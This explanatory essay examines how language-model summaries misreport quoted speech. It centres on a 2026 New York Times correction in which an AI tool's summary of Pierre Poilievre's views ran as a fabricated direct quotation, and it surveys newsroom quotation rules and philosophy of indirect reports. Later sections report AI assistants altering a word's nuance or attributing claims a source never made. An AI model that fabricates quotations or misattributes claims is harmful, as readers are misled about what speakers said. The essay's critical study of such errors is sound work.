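# When Paraphrase Becomes Fabrication in Language Model Summaries of Quoted Speech

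## Two ways to misreport what someone said

Language models can misreport what someone said in two ways when they summarize speeches, interviews and articles. They can put words inside quotation marks that the speaker never used, and they can convey something that the speaker neither said nor meant. Either fault can occur without the other. Because every summary leaves things out and rewords much of the rest, it is hard to say where acceptable compression ends and misrepresentation begins.

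The New York Times printed an example in April 2026. Over the preceding months, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had persuaded five opposition members of Parliament, four of them Conservatives, to join his Liberal Party. On 13 April the Liberals won three by-elections and with them a majority (Stevis-Gridneff, 2026, *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada's Liberal Party*). In an article dated 14 April, Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, on the defectors. The quotation ran on page A7 of the print edition and stayed online for more than two weeks, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy.

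On 1 May the editors replaced it and added a note. They wrote that the remark was an AI tool's summary of Poilievre's views, which the tool had "rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked it. Tobitt (2026) reproduces both versions in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette. The editors did not name the tool, and the paper had no further comment for the Columbia Journalism Review (*Erroneous AI*, 2026). It is therefore unclear what the reporter asked for, or whether the tool had the text of any speech to work from.

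The article falsely quoted Poilievre as calling the defectors "turncoats" in a March speech and telling them, if they had "any shred of integrity left", to give up their seats that same night and "run in a by-election tomorrow". The replacement quotation comes from an April speech, in which he gave a "personal opinion" that when a member "switches parties", constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". The two passages share little beyond "the people" and the word "Liberal". In the fuller text of their note, which the software developer Willison (2026) copied to his blog, the editors added that Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats" in "that speech". They were referring to the April speech, but they also described the whole remark as a machine's summary, which means it was not a quotation from the March speech either.

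The demand also changed. In *Poilievre right to support recall legislation in Ottawa*, Terrazzano (2026) explains recall petitions on behalf of the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which campaigns for them. Voters collect signatures, enough signatures force a by-election, and the member may stand again. In the invented version, the defector acts at once and out of shame, whereas in the real one the voters act, if enough of them sign, and only after Parliament has passed a law to let them. The invented version also omits Poilievre's main target in the April passage, Carney and his "dirty backroom Liberal deals".

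A reader who had followed Canadian politics that month might still have found the false quotation believable, because the tool caught Poilievre's temper fairly well. CFJC Today reported that he spoke in the House of Commons of "politicians who betrayed their voters", which is close to "turncoats". He also held one defector, Marilyn Gladu, to her own earlier view that floor crossers should face by-elections, according to Now Toronto's *Is Pierre Poilievre's leadership on the line*. But the tool got his proposal wrong. Ritchie and Morrison (2026) noted for the Canadian Press, in *Poilievre fires back at questions about his leadership after fourth floor crossing*, that he stopped short of promising to try to ban the practice, and that in 2012 he had helped vote down a bill to do so.

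### Quotation, paraphrase and summary

A *direct quotation* puts words in quotation marks and presents them as a speaker's own wording. A *partial quotation* does the same with a fragment inside the reporter's own sentence. A *paraphrase* uses the reporter's words, without quotation marks, to report what someone said.

In the Canadian Press story, Ritchie and Morrison quote Poilievre directly ("I don't comment on rumours"), quote Gladu partially, as saying that the country needs "a serious leader", and paraphrase Poilievre's opinion that constituents should be able to petition to force a by-election if their member defects. This opinion looks like the remark the Times later quoted, or another version of it. If so, the paraphrase replaces "throw them out" with drier, more exact wording. Readers wouldn't mistake that wording for his, because it isn't in quotation marks.

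A *summary* is a shorter account of a longer text, and it may contain any mixture of quotation and paraphrase. Researchers call a summary extractive when it copies sentences from the source and abstractive when it rewords them. Many summaries fall in between, because a system may also copy part of a sentence or fuse several sentences into new wording. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on using question answering to check summaries, found that factual errors became more frequent as the summaries copied less. Its systems were far weaker than those of 2026, so error rates from that period are weak evidence about current ones. The reason for the pattern still applies, because any system can mislead through what it selects and where it puts it, but one that rewords can also mislead through the new words.

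### How a model writes a summary

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the procedure. The model takes all the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. This probability is written $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, where $w_i$ is token number *i* and $w_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

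A language model writes a summary the same way it writes any other text, by continuing what is in its context, which here is the source text and an instruction. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* describes an early method of putting "tl;dr" after an article and letting the model continue. The source text makes some words much more likely than others, but it doesn't force the model to use any of them. The model chooses the words after an opening quotation mark the same way it chooses any others, so it reproduces the speaker's words only where they are the likely continuation. In text about politicians who change parties, for example, "resign" is a likely word after "they should", regardless of what a particular politician proposed.

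Models can copy text, and often do it well. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text, in several small models. They found that some heads copy token by token, while others carry over the meaning of whole words. When they disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to repeat a sentence, it returned a fluent paraphrase. The original sentence was about a man rereading his own comments "not without pleasure". The model kept the "opalescent light" and the "fiery orb", but changed the order and left out the pleasure. Feucht and colleagues present this as copying the meaning without every token, which is fair for most of the sentence, though the paraphrase also lost a small part of the meaning. The experiment shows that these models have separate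 routes for copying a sentence's meaning and its wording, and that the meaning route can produce a convincing sentence without the other. It does not show that the same thing happens when an undamaged model summarizes the news.

Standard models also lack a dedicated copy operation. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added an extra output that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token from there, and their models improved. It is harder to tell how much the lack of this operation matters for quotation. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce long strings exactly. But the researchers made those strings repetitive, building many from just two symbols, and a politician's sentence gives a model far fewer chances to lose its place.

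*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test closer to real quoting, in which several models had to extract parents' concerns from special education interview transcripts and give a quotation for each. The instruction asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not explicitly require exact quotations. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted verbatim 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 47% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 41%. The latter two both rose to 59% when the check ignored punctuation. Further training on examples with exact quotations raised another model's rate from 25% to 81%. The main test had only ten interviews, so the ranking is not very reliable, but such wide gaps under the same instruction fit the idea that copying is a habit that training makes more or less likely.

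### Wording errors and meaning errors

A *wording error* occurs when the words in quotation marks are not the words the speaker used. The result is an *altered quotation* if it partly matches what the speaker said, or a *fabricated quotation* if it corresponds to nothing the speaker is known to have said. A *meaning error* occurs when the report, with or without quotation marks, conveys something the speaker did not say or mean.

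Meaning errors are often small. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how chatbots with web search cite their sources, grades each citing sentence on a five-level scale. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" would miss a claim that appears in the source but has lost a critical qualifier or changed direction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models casting doubt on findings that the source presents as proven, by replacing "confirmed" with "claims" or adding "supposedly". The same changes in a summary of quoted speech would make the speaker sound less sure than she was.

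The two kinds of error combine in four ways. Suppose a mayor tells her council, "I will not raise property taxes this year unless the province cuts our grant."

| Words | Meaning | The report |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The mayor said, "I will not raise property taxes this year unless the province cuts our grant." |
| Wrong | Right | The mayor said, "I won't put property taxes up this year unless the province reduces our grant." |
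| Right | Wrong | The mayor said, "I will not raise property taxes this year." |
| Wrong | Wrong | The mayor said, "Taxes are going up, and people had better get used to it." |

Nobody objects to the exact quotation in full, and nobody defends the invented threat. People disagree about the reworded promise and the clipped one.

A reader who relies on the reworded promise will form no false belief about taxes. But quotation marks also present the speaker's choice of words as evidence of her mood, care and certainty, and an opponent may hold her to the exact phrase next year. The writer or model that changed the words judges whether the meaning has survived, and the reader sees only the result. The test in US libel law is whether the change altered the meaning, while many newsrooms forbid the change itself.

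The clipped promise has a different defence, because the mayor did say those words in that order and a recording would prove it. But she made a conditional promise, and the report made it unconditional. This is an *out-of-context quotation*, a word-for-word quotation whose meaning changes because of what the reporter left out around it. Every quotation leaves out nearly everything the speaker said, so an omission is a fault only if the missing words would have changed what a reasonable reader took from the rest. Two honest editors may differ on that. This has also happened to Poilievre. In 2024 the Canadian network CTV joined several clips of him into a single misleading quote. CTV apologized for an error, but Maher's *Conservative leader fights with broadcaster* reports that his party thought it was deliberate.

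The two disputed cases also need different checks. A program that searches the source for the quoted string (*verbatim match*) will flag the reworded promise and pass the clipped one. A program that compares meanings should pass the reworded promise and flag the clipped one, provided it has the mayor's whole sentence and gives the condition enough weight.

The Times quotation does not fit in one row of the table, because a single quotation can contain both accurate and inaccurate claims. Its words are wrong throughout. The editors described it as a summary of his views, and it does convey his contempt and the general idea that voters should have a say. But it misstates his proposal, which is what a reader would most likely have repeated. It also implies that he stood up in March and said these words, which would be false even if the summary had matched his views.

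### Faithfulness and factuality

So far the source has been the speaker's own words, but a model usually works from something less direct, such as a transcript or another journalist's article. A summary's faithfulness and factuality can then differ. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source, even if the source is wrong, and *factuality* is agreement with the world, regardless of the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) established this distinction in summarization research. Its human annotators found substantial amounts of invented content in the output of every system they examined.

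Suppose the mayor also says that the city has not raised property taxes in ten years, when it raised them four years ago. A summary that reads "The city has not raised property taxes in ten years" is faithful to her speech but false. Adding "the mayor said" makes the sentence true, because it is then a claim about what she said.

Attribution gives no such protection when the source has itself misquoted someone. If a model had summarized the Times article on 20 April, before the correction, and copied the "turncoats" sentence exactly, with Poilievre's name attached, the summary would have been faithful to its source and passed a verbatim match. It would still have misinformed readers about what Poilievre said, and finding the error would have required checking the speech rather than the article.

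## What quotation marks promise

Only the quotation marks gave readers of the Times article reason to think that "turncoats" was Poilievre's own word. In *A "Rational Interpretation" of Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc*, a law review note on a libel case, Walsh (1991) describes the shared understanding that a paraphrase is the writer's interpretation of what someone said, while words in quotation marks are the speaker's actual words. The New York Times likewise tells its writers in its Guidelines on Integrity that readers should be able to assume a speaker said every word between the marks.

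A few lines later, the Times tells writers that they should "omit extraneous syllables like 'um' and may judiciously delete false starts" (quoted in Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?*, 2026). So even the Times does not promise to reproduce every sound the speaker made. How much more a reporter may change depends on the newsroom.

### What reporters may change

The Associated Press has the strictest policy of the big agencies, stated in *Telling the Story*: "We do not alter quotations, even to correct grammatical errors or word usage." Its Stylebook, which much of the American press follows, lets reporters remove "casual minor tongue slips", but only with "extreme caution" and an ellipsis to mark the gap. A trainee who quoted that entry in UCSC Science Notes found it draconian and realized they had already broken it by cutting "well, you know" from the middle of a quotation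 without marking the cut. At the Times, the same reporter could have dropped an "um" without marking it.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* says "Quotes are sacrosanct" but allows some changes. A reporter may delete a redundant word or clause if the meaning stays the same, and the rule does not mention ellipses. Correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but rewording an entire phrase is not. The Canadian Press's 2013 stylebook, which St. Thomas University's *Using Sources in Journalism* condenses for students, went further. It let reporters correct slips of grammar, remove "ah" and "um", and fix typing errors in emails and texts.

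When a sentence has bad grammar, reporters at the Associated Press and the Times can instead remove the quotation marks and paraphrase. The Associated Press says the paraphrase must be completely true to the original, and that reporters should not use a remark too murky to paraphrase accurately. Journalism teachers also disagree about correcting quotations. NC State University's survey of textbooks found one that called cleaning up quotations necessary, because people don't speak concisely, and another that allowed only the speaker's exact words. A third allowed grammar corrections only for people who aren't used to talking to journalists.

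For longer cuts, most of these organizations rely on the ellipsis. The Associated Press tells reporters to use it rarely, never in a way that alters the meaning, and not at the beginning or end of a quotation. Poynter (2026), the journalism institute, explains the last rule by noting that readers already know they are not getting the whole speech. The Times prefers that its writers close the quotation, name the speaker again and open a new one, so that nobody can read the two pieces as continuous speech.

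Additions are less common than cuts and in one way worse, because they put words the speaker never used inside the quotation marks. Reporters usually put added words in square brackets to label them as their own. The Associated Press tells reporters to avoid brackets, originally because news wires could not transmit them, and to use parentheses or rewrite the sentence instead. Ren LaForme, Poynter's managing editor, has a better reason to avoid them. He argues that a quotation that needs brackets to make sense needs context, which the reporter can supply outside the quotation marks, where it can't look like meddling.

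A cut becomes more dangerous when it joins words the speaker said far apart. In November 2025 the BBC apologized to Donald Trump for a documentary that had joined two parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, spoken more than 50 minutes apart. The BBC conceded that the edit was misleading and fell short of its own standards, as Tony Cavin (2025), NPR's managing editor for standards and practices, pointed out on air. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo for producers at the US public broadcaster PBS, distinguishes editing that condenses a remark from editing that creates a statement the speaker never made, even one that sounds like something the speaker might have said. Under the memo's guidance, producers should not break apart a sentence's subject, verb and object, or replace any of them with words from elsewhere in the interview. When producers need to jump, a visual cue can show viewers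 that time has passed.

NPR producers may tidy an ordinary guest's remarks, but they may not edit inside a remark by the president, the vice president or a major-party candidate, even to cut an "um" or shorten a pause. Cavin explained that listeners may have heard the original and would suspect NPR of putting "a thumb on the scale", that a president's words can move markets, and that making a speaker sound more coherent than he was changes his tone. The Associated Press bans internal audio edits for newsmakers in general, though a manager may allow an overly long pause to be shortened.

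The promise hardly applies to translated quotations, since none of the words are the speaker's. Reuters asks for idiomatic English with a tone equivalent to the original, and warns against "pedantic literalness". The Associated Press asks for a faithful translation and, where it matters, a note of the language spoken. The reader gets a paraphrase in quotation marks, which people accept because no other kind of quotation is available. Reuters also warns that if a French politician gives an interview to an American paper, translating the published English back into French will almost certainly produce the wrong words and may produce very different ones. It advises reporters in that position to use fewer quotations and more reported speech.

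### Summaries in quotation marks

British headline writers put quotation marks, usually single ones, around words that nobody said. The marks can mean that the newspaper is summarizing someone else's claim in its own words. Readers can't tell this use from direct quotation by looking at the marks, because British publishers also use single marks for direct quotations.

In December 2025, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most British newspapers, had to decide whether a newspaper could put a paraphrase in quotation marks. At the Glastonbury festival that June, the singer of the duo Bob Vylan led the crowd in chanting "death, death to the IDF", the Israeli army. The Daily Mail's front page referred to a "vile 'death to Israelis' chant". A reader, Jean Pierre Dias, complained that the quotation marks presented this as the band's wording, and that calling for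 the death of an army differs from calling for the death of a nationality. The newspaper answered that it had summarized the chant rather than quoted it, and that most Jewish Israelis serve or have served in the army.

In *02639-25 Dias v Daily Mail* (2025), IPSO's committee found no breach. It held that words in single quotation marks may differ from the words spoken if the coverage makes clear what the speaker actually said and the summary does not mislead or distort. The Mail met the first condition by printing the real chants on the same front page. On the second, the committee called the paper's reading "heavily disputed", but found that the paper had an adequate basis for it and was entitled to hold it. A similar headline in the Mail on Sunday drew 123 complaints and the same decision, as Tobitt reported in *Mail on Sunday Bob Vylan 'death to Israelis' splash 'not misleading'*.

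A newspaper can meet the first condition and still fail the second. In an earlier case, the Daily Telegraph defended a headline about an inquest as a paraphrase in single quotation marks. IPSO agreed that the meaning of the marks varies with context, according to Press Gazette, but found the headline significantly inaccurate. The headline presented a dead man's worry about a travellers' camp as the cause of his death, when the inquest had heard only that the worry contributed. IPSO ruled against the headline even though the article below it reported the inquest's findings correctly, as iMediaEthics noted in *Daily Telegraph Corrects Suicide Pact, Travellers Movement Story after IPSO Complaint*.

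British editors are much less forgiving in the body of an article, even under the same code. The Financial Times applies IPSO's code but has its own complaints commissioner, Callus, who ruled in 2018 on a report about a toilet roll maker. The chairman had said in a press release that an oversupply of paper reels "shows no sign of abating". The newspaper reported him as saying, without quotation marks, that the pressure on prices showed no sign of abating, and then quoted ten of his words exactly. Callus dismissed the complaint in *Adjudication* because the reworded part was a fair paraphrase. He said he would have found a breach if the newspaper had put that part in quotation marks, even though the meaning was not substantially different.

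Callus also explained why the article was written that way. The rule on direct quotations is so strict, he wrote, that reporters habitually paraphrase most of a remark and quote only the part that needs no cleaning up. The habit is sound as long as the paraphrase is fair. But the quoted fragment makes the whole sentence seem more credible, and a reader who sees ten exact words may not notice where the reporter's wording begins.

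The headline convention has critics outside journalism. The physics laboratory CERN, in its style entry on *quotation marks*, forbids its writers to use them to soften a headline. Its example is a Higgs boson that somebody has "found", where the quotation marks leave it unclear whether the particle was found. IPSO's first condition also depends on people reading the article, but many see only the headline online, without the text that is supposed to justify it.

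The false Poilievre quotation would have failed under any of these approaches. The editors' explanation that it was really a summary sounds like the Daily Mail's defence of its sub-heading. But the Poilievre quotation was presented as his direct speech in the body of an article, without his real words nearby, and it misstated his proposal.

### The parliamentary record

The UK Parliament's written standard for its official record, Hansard, allows more tidying of speech than any American newsroom's. Hansard prints what members say in the first person and without quotation marks. Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, defines the record as "substantially the verbatim report", though not strictly verbatim, a definition that goes back to a 1907 select committee. Hansard's editors omit repetitions and redundancies and correct obvious mistakes, but they may leave out "nothing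 that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument".

Those few words settle several points on which the newsrooms differ. Editors routinely correct grammar without marking the changes. They must preserve more than the gist, however. Cutting a member's example would break the rule even if the conclusion remained, because the example illustrated the argument. A summary could never meet this standard, since much of summarizing is leaving out examples.

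Hansard's editors have gone beyond their definition. The linguist Sandra Mollin's 2007 article *The Hansard Hazard* compared the official text with recordings. Besides dropping hesitations and unfinished sentences, as expected, the editors had replaced some of the members' words and constructions with more formal ones. This doesn't badly mislead people reading Hansard itself, because the same convention covers every member and anyone who doubts a passage can watch the debate. But when a reporter quotes a sentence from Hansard in a newspaper, the quotation marks imply a stricter standard, which the edited sentence may not meet. A language model that copied the sentence perfectly would make the same mistake, and checking for a verbatim match against Hansard would not catch it.

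### Is verbatim quotation a fiction?

If official reporters with recordings change members' words, one may doubt that anyone quotes verbatim, and there is fairly good evidence for that doubt. In 1989 the linguist Adrienne Lehrer compared newspaper quotations with recordings of the original events. Many of the quotations were not word for word, though the changes seldom distorted the speaker's meaning. More than twenty years later, the linguistics blog Language Log checked how reporters had quoted a speech in Iowa by the presidential candidate Mitt Romney, which it said it had picked at random. According to its post *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, no two reporters quoted him the same way and none quoted him accurately. One speech is not enough to estimate an error rate, but these were professionals quoting a public event that others had recorded.

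Goodale (1991), a press lawyer, wrote after the US Supreme Court ruled on altered quotations in the Masson case that, "whether we like it or not", most journalists change quotations a great deal of the time. He attributed this to the difficulty of catching a long interview word for word on a deadline, not to malice. He was arguing for leniency towards the press, so he had no reason to play the practice down. Reporters who began to carry tape recorders learned how much journalists had been tidying quotations. In the Los Angeles Times article *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, the Chicago columnist Mike Royko said that when he recorded city council meetings and printed the results, readers thought for a while that he was joking, because they "didn't know aldermen talked that way".

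Speakers' own reports are weak evidence of how often reporters misquote them. *Accuracy Matters*, a 2005 study by Scott Maier, surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited as sources. They found errors in 61% of the stories. That figure includes errors of every kind, such as wrong numbers and misleading headlines, so it is only an upper limit on the share of stories with a misquotation that the source noticed. Sources also remember their own wording poorly. Jon Franklin, who won two Pulitzer Prizes, told the American Journalism Review that people had accused him of changing quotations, but never one that he had actually changed.

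In *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig gave this doubt a theoretical basis. They argued that someone who quotes demonstrates what another person said rather than describing it, much as one might show how a neighbour walks. Demonstrations are selective, so a person imitating the walk wants the audience to notice the stoop and the short steps but ignore his shoes. Someone who quotes likewise chooses which aspects of the original to depict, such as the words, the accent, the tone of voice or the speaker's annoyance. When people in conversation say things like "and he goes, blah blah blah", listeners don't take "blah blah blah" to be his actual words. On this view, a quotation can reproduce the speaker's exact words, but it doesn't have to do so to count as a quotation.

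This is persuasive as an account of conversation, and it explains why readers forgive a missing "um". But it undermines the newsroom rules less than it seems to. If a quotation depicts selected aspects of speech, what matters is which aspects the audience takes it to depict, and newspapers have long told readers that it depicts the words. Print can't reproduce a voice or a shrug, so it has little else to depict. A friend who imitates the voice perfectly has still demonstrated something even if the words are wrong, but a newspaper that gets the words wrong has only a paraphrase.

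Clark and Gerrig's point about selection also helps with a harder case, in which a newspaper was too exact. In February 2026 the New York Times quoted Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at a security conference in Munich with her "um"s and "uh"s left in, contrary to its own guideline, in an article whose headline mentioned "some stumbles". To find out how unusual this was, Rahul Bhargava, a journalism professor, used a language model to extract 36,045 quotations from 8,066 articles that 45 popular US news sites had published on the same day. He reports for Northeastern University that eight of the quotations contained "um", and that Ocasio-Cortez was the only politician among the eight. The count shows that printing "um" was rare, but not how often reporters remove it, because he had no transcripts to compare and many quotations come from press releases and emails, in which nobody says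 "um". When almost everyone else is quoted as fluent, a faithful record of one person's hesitations gives readers the impression that she in particular was struggling.

Fairness of this kind worries reporters more than the rulebooks suggest. A former Newfoundland correspondent for the Canadian Press, writing for the Canadian Journalism Foundation, recalled asking himself why he should clean up a premier's slip and not a fisherman's. A reporter could tidy everybody's quotes or nobody's. NPR tidies those of ordinary people but not those of presidents, because a president's words carry far more weight. The Times, in Munich, left in one politician's stumbles. An editor can defend NPR's choice as a policy but would find it hard to defend the Times's that way.

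Quotation marks still mean something when reporters tidy quotes within the rules. These reporters delete words and at most fix a verb, so nearly every remaining word is the speaker's, in the speaker's order. The reporter has also heard the original words, so she knows what she removed and can answer for it. In its guidance on writing a quotation policy, the Online News Association asks journalists to make as few changes as they can and to have a good reason for each. Nobody could give such a reason for the Poilievre quotation, because nobody had edited it from an original.

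But the Romney speech shows that hearing the words is not enough, and a recording helps only if someone goes back to it. The Associated Press reported that Senator Rand Paul said voters wanted a candidate who would round people up and send them back to Mexico. He had said that they "don't want" one, but a transcript dropped the word "don't". The strictest quotation rule in American journalism did not prevent the error. Editors corrected it by checking the tape and retracting the story, according to WORLD's *An error that reflects liberal assumptions*.

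The Canadian Press had a rule that reporters with no recording should paraphrase rather than try to remember the words and put them in quotation marks. The rule applies equally well to language models. A model with an accurate transcript in its context is roughly like a reporter with a tape, and can in principle tidy quotes within the same limits, but a model with only a general impression of a politician's views is like the reporter who is trying to remember.

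### One sentence under five standards

Suppose the mayor from the earlier examples says to her council about a new bus timetable, "Well, um, the drivers, the drivers wasn't told about it until Friday, and I think that's on us." An editor might make four changes, each going further than the last.

| Change | Associated Press | The Times | Reuters | Canadian Press (2013) | Hansard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
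| Drop "um" | With an ellipsis, if at all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drop the first "the drivers" | With an ellipsis, if at all | Yes | Yes | With an ellipsis | Yes |
| "wasn't" becomes "weren't" | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| "that's on us" becomes "we are to blame" | No | No | No | No | Not by its definition |

A Reuters reporter could print "The drivers weren't told about it until Friday, and I think that's on us", which slightly changes one of the mayor's words. An Associated Press reporter would probably paraphrase the first half instead of quoting it. Even a Canadian Press reporter should hesitate to write "weren't", because the rule covers slips, and if the mayor grew up saying "the drivers wasn't", that is her dialect.

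The last change is the only one that all five rule out. It replaces her words with the editor's at the point where her choice of words tells the reader most. "We are to blame" is grammatical and means nearly the same as "that's on us", but it sounds like a finding against the city, whereas "that's on us" is how someone takes responsibility in conversation.

Cutting "I think" is a closer call. Some editors would call the phrase redundant, since people often say it without meaning much by it, and Reuters permits the deletion of a redundant clause. Others would say that the cut turns an opinion into an admission, and that an ellipsis would not help because readers could not tell that it replaced an expression of doubt.

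All of these newsrooms would allow the forbidden wording without quotation marks, so the reporter could write that the mayor said the city was to blame. Readers would then know that the words were the reporter's, but not that the mayor had said "I think".

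## When a paraphrase still says what the speaker said

A reporter who leaves out quotation marks no longer claims to give the speaker's exact words, but she still claims that the speaker said something to that effect. So "The mayor said the city was to blame" can be false even if the mayor talked about blame. Philosophers call such a sentence an indirect speech report and have long disagreed about what makes one true. They usually have conversation in mind, but the question matters just as much for summaries of speeches, which consist mostly of indirect reports.

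### Samesaying

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known answer in *On Saying That* (1968), which begins with a puzzle. People can understand endlessly many sentences of the form "Galileo said that ...", so the clause after "said that" must get its meaning from its parts, as other clauses do. But if it does, replacing one name with another name for the same thing should never change whether the report is true, and it seems that it can. Someone who says that Venus is an inferior planet (one that orbits closer to the sun than the earth does) has not obviously said that the Evening Star is one, although Venus is the Evening Star.

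One solution is to treat the words after "said that" as if they were in quotation marks. Davidson rejected this because a reporter who merely mentions a sentence says nothing with it, and a report should say what the speaker said. He instead split the report in two, so that "Galileo said that the earth moves" becomes "Galileo said that. The earth moves." Here "that" points to the reporter's next utterance. The first half is true if something Galileo uttered makes him and the reporter *samesayers*, which requires her words to be "the same in import here and now as his then and there". Changing a name in the second half changes what "that" points to, and because the halves are logically separate, no rule of logic guarantees that the first half stays true.

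There are two objections to splitting a report of speech into independent halves. English speakers often put the reported verb into the past, as in "Galileo said that the earth moved". The whole sentence reports Galileo correctly, but "The earth moved" on its own doesn't match his remark, which was about the present. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, concludes that the halves cannot be independent. Tsohatzidis (2015), in *Truth ascriptions, falsity ascriptions, and the paratactic analysis of indirect discourse*, argues that the split also doesn't allow some obviously valid inferences from a report of what someone said to the conclusion that it was true or false.

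Someone writing a summary could accept both objections and still want to know when two people are samesayers. Davidson was more permissive about this than his definition suggests. He imagined a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it makes more sense to report that he said there was an orange in the refrigerator, and repeating "hippopotamus" would misreport him. There may also be no single correct replacement, because a listener can't always tell whether a speaker has odd beliefs or is using words oddly. Davidson held that if there is one right way to report a remark, there are others that use sentences with different meanings.

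### Reports made for a purpose

Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, argued against the assumption that "A said that p" is a true report exactly when p is the content of A's sentence, roughly what it literally expresses. A sentence uttered on a given occasion has at most one such content, so the assumption allows only one correct report of it, but English speakers accept many. If Bill Clinton describes his economic programme at length, a journalist can truly report that he says he'll cut taxes, even if he never used those words or any that mean the same. If a professor is asked whether Alice passed and answers "I didn't fail any students", a colleague can report that he said Alice passed. And when someone leaves a dreadful talk muttering "That was, like, really good", the correct report is that he didn't like it much.

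Matching content also doesn't guarantee a correct report. Suppose Benson says, "A fortnight is two weeks," and a student reports that Benson said two weeks are two weeks. If "fortnight" and "two weeks" mean the same, the content hasn't changed, but the report turns a useful remark into an empty one. Cappelen and Lepore see no theoretical gain that would justify overruling ordinary speakers about such cases. They conclude that matching content is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct report, and that correctness also depends on what the reporter wants to convey and what her audience already knows. They keep the idea of samesaying but broaden it, and leave competent speakers to judge each case.

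Two replies in the journal Mind & Language keep the assumption but narrow it. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) limits it to what people literally say when they speak literally. *What is meant by 'what is said'?* limits it to saying in roughly the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, which excludes what a speaker merely implies. On either view, the professor implied that Alice passed but didn't say it.

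The philosopher Steven Gross raises a more damaging objection with an example that *What Is Said and Indirect Speech Reports* (Odrowąż-Sypniewska, 2012) develops. A woman remarks that Julia went to Whole Foods. Her friend knows that Julia is Ann's younger daughter and that his listener wouldn't recognize the name, so he reports that the woman said Ann's younger daughter went to the supermarket. By Cappelen and Lepore's standard, his report is correct. But the woman didn't know who Julia's mother was. Ann, who had given Julia up for adoption and kept it secret, now accuses the woman of betrayal. The woman should be able to answer that she never said what her friend reported.

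Odrowąż-Sypniewska concludes that people use "said that" in at least four ways. A reporter may try to give what the speaker literally said or what he thinks the speaker meant, and he may put either one in terms that suit his audience. His sentence is purely a report only when he sticks to the literal content. Otherwise he adds something of his own and may be held responsible for it.

This seems right, and it matters more for a published summary than for conversation. Ann's acquaintance knew his listener, who could have asked him for the exact words. A language model has no reliable information about what its readers know, and a reader who sees "the mayor said" in a news summary will hold the mayor responsible for what follows. Cappelen and Lepore are right that people accept loose reports, probably in part because they can usually notice and correct the looseness in conversation.

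### Where compression changes the meaning

A paraphrase can go wrong in at least six ways. Each row of the table shows a remark the mayor makes to her council and two paraphrases of it by a reporter, one acceptable and one not.

| What changes | The mayor's words | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "We'll fix the bridge before we build a pool." | The mayor said repairs to the bridge would come before a new pool. | The mayor said the city would not build a pool. |
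| Scope | "Riders on our two night routes feel unsafe." | The mayor said riders on the night buses feel unsafe. | The mayor said bus riders feel unsafe. |
| Certainty | "The new timetable may have cost us riders." | The mayor said the new timetable might have put riders off. | The mayor said the new timetable had driven riders away. |
| Reporting verb | "We spent two million on consultants last year." | The mayor said the city spent two million on consultants. | The mayor admitted that the city spent two million on consultants. |
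| Whose view | "The union thinks the depot is dangerous." | The mayor said the union considers the depot dangerous. | The mayor said the depot is dangerous. |
| Conditions and context | "If the inspection goes well, the library will reopen in May." | The mayor said the library would reopen in May if it passed inspection. | The mayor said the library would reopen in May. |

The acceptable paraphrases also lose details. "Riders on the night buses" drops the number of night routes, which hardly matters unless the city is about to cut one.

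### Content and scope

Changing one word can be enough to change the content. In mid-2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists put news questions to four AI assistants, then classified the failures in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In one example, Spain's RTVE asked what Marine Le Pen had done. ChatGPT's answer described Jordan Bardella, her successor as leader of the French party National Rally and a possible presidential candidate, as lacking "experience". The source had suggested that he lacked "preparation", and RTVE's evaluator called the difference "a very relevant nuance". Many people would swap the two words in conversation without noticing, but a lack of experience is no fault in a young politician, while a lack of preparation is a criticism of how he has used his time.

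In another answer, ChatGPT credited a reporter for the Finnish broadcaster Yle with writing that the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán had weakened the independence of the judiciary. The reporter had written about Orbán's concentration of power, but ChatGPT added the claim about the judiciary. Other critics of Orbán have made that claim, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt the attribution.

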